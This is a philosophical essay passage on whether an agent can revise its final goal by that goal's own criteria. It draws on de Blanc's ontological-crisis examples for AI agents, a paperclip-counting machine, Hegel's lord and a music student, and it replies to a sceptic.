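The argument for goal preservation assumes that an agent can score every future by its present goal, which is not always true. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent that changes its ontology, its model of what the world contains. His example is an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then replaces classical physics with a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined and may not appear at all. In the earlier notation, V₀ assigns no value to the states the agent now believes in. Before the agent can keep its goal, it has to decide what would count as the same goal.

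People go through such crises too. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* gives the example of a believer who loses his faith in God, so that aims he based on it stop making sense.

De Blanc's solution is to translate the new states into the old ones and score them accordingly. If U is the old utility function and φ is a map from the new model to the old, the new utility function is U(φ(*s*)), averaged over probabilities where φ is uncertain. He chooses φ so that each model can simulate the other as accurately as possible, in its predictions both of what the agent will see and of what its actions will do. In his test case, an agent thinks it is in a corridor with four locations and has the goal of standing at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. It then learns that there are five locations. A computer search found this map:

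| New location | Old location it corresponds to |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with probability about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The right-hand end of the old corridor corresponds to the right-hand end of the new one, so the agent should stand at location 5, as most people would expect.

The result is less obvious if the goal was to stand at location 3 of the old corridor. The same map gives a score of 1 to new location 4 and about 0.5 to new location 3. In effect, the agent treats its goal as "one step from the right-hand end". But old location 3 was also two steps from the left-hand end, and that description would put the agent at new location 3. Both descriptions picked out the same place in the four-location corridor, and nothing in the corridor's structure shows which one mattered.

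Colthurst (2013) made the more technical objection that when the new model is finer than the old one, the translated scores will change in abrupt steps. Someone replied that φ gives probabilities, so the scores can change smoothly. That removes the steps but does not settle what the goal was for. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and hopes that others will find better ones.

The believer has the same trouble. Suppose he fed the poor because he thought God commanded it. When he loses his faith, he may go on feeding them, look for another authority to obey, or conclude that nothing matters. If he believed God commanded it because hunger is terrible, his old goal supports continuing to feed them. If he cared only about obeying, translating that goal can't recover a concern for the hungry that was never part of it.

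### Four conditions for revision from within

These cases suggest what a final goal must be like if someone is to revise it by its own criteria.

A final goal can supply the criteria for its own revision only if there is more to the goal than its formulation states. If the formulation is the whole goal, every outcome that satisfies the formulation satisfies the goal, and the agent can fail only by not achieving enough of it. That failure calls for more effort or better means rather than a revised goal.

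The agent must also be able to recognize the failure. If only an observer can see it, as often happens in Hegel's *Phenomenology*, the agent may end up with a better goal, but the failure was not its reason for adopting that goal.

Then the failure has to come from the agent's formulation of the goal, not from her means. She can test this by imagining that she has satisfied the formulation completely. If her complaint would disappear, she needed better means, but if it would remain or grow stronger, the formulation is at fault.

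These three conditions justify criticizing a goal but not adopting another. Justifying a successor requires some basis in the original goal for selecting it, or at least for ranking the candidates. Otherwise the agent must choose by her other values, by somebody else's, or at random.

The paperclip machine cannot even begin to revise its goal, because the goal is a number and the machine has no idea of what paperclips are for against which to judge that number. Five paperclips are a poor result only because 100 would be better. A machine that was unsure which objects its makers meant by "paperclip" would do better, because it could investigate, as the trustee does. Hegel's lord comes closest to revising the goal itself.

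| | Machine that counts paperclips | Machine unsure what counts as a paperclip | Hegel's lord |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is more to the goal than its formulation | No | Yes, its makers' meaning | Yes, recognition that counts |
| The agent can register the failure | There is none to register | Yes, by investigating | Yes, in his disappointment |
| The failure would survive better means | No | Yes | Yes |
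| Something in the goal selects a successor | No | Yes | Only partly |

Hegel's lord wants to be independent of everyone and to have someone confirm that he is, and dominating others more completely only makes him more dissatisfied. If he gives up the demand for independence, he has replaced his goal, because he now accepts a dependence that it ruled out. But his wish for recognition that counts leaves open whose recognition he should seek.

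Meeting all four conditions would not make the new goal a good one. Joseph Raz, in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, points out that a murderer can't give himself a reason to poison someone just by making it his goal to kill that person. If a murderer wanted his victim to suffer knowingly and found that poison worked too quickly, he could revise his idea of a successful murder from within.

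### Was the goal ever fixed?

A sceptic can accept the four conditions and use them to argue against the immanent critic. He may say that if there was more to a goal than its formulation, the real goal included the extra part all along. On this view, the agent has either found out what she wanted or decided something she had left open, and in neither case has a fixed final goal supplied the criteria for its own revision.

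The sceptic is right about the trustee. The donor meant something definite, and carrying it out was already the trustee's goal before he knew what it was. The lord's case is harder to dismiss this way. Before the fight, he would have refused to rely on an equal, and he risked his life for the independence he had in mind. It is more plausible that he had two aims, mistook them for one, and gave up independence when he found that he could not have both. He did judge one aim by the other, as the sceptic may say, but both were parts of the goal he began with, so he did not need a standard from outside it. The paperclip machine's goal does not have separate parts like these.

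The music student set out without a complete account of what appreciating music involved or what she would come to love. The philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum, in *Rational Powers in Action III*, connects instrumental rationality with "indeterminate ends", and much of what people do seems to fit this description. Someone baking a cake for a friend, for example, need not have decided exactly how good it must be or how much of the afternoon to spend on it. After a year, the student may be dissatisfied with a way of listening that she would once have counted as success, and she can explain what she used to miss. A sceptic who says she merely filled in a blank understates how much her standard has changed.

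The sceptic is still right about any final goal that is single and fully determinate. Such a goal can give an agent reason to change its means, its motives or even, under pressure, the goal itself, but it gives the agent no grounds for judging the goal mistaken. Few people have goals like that, which leaves room for immanent critique. But immanent critics cannot then claim that the old goal determined the new one, because a goal open enough to allow revision can usually be revised in more than one way.
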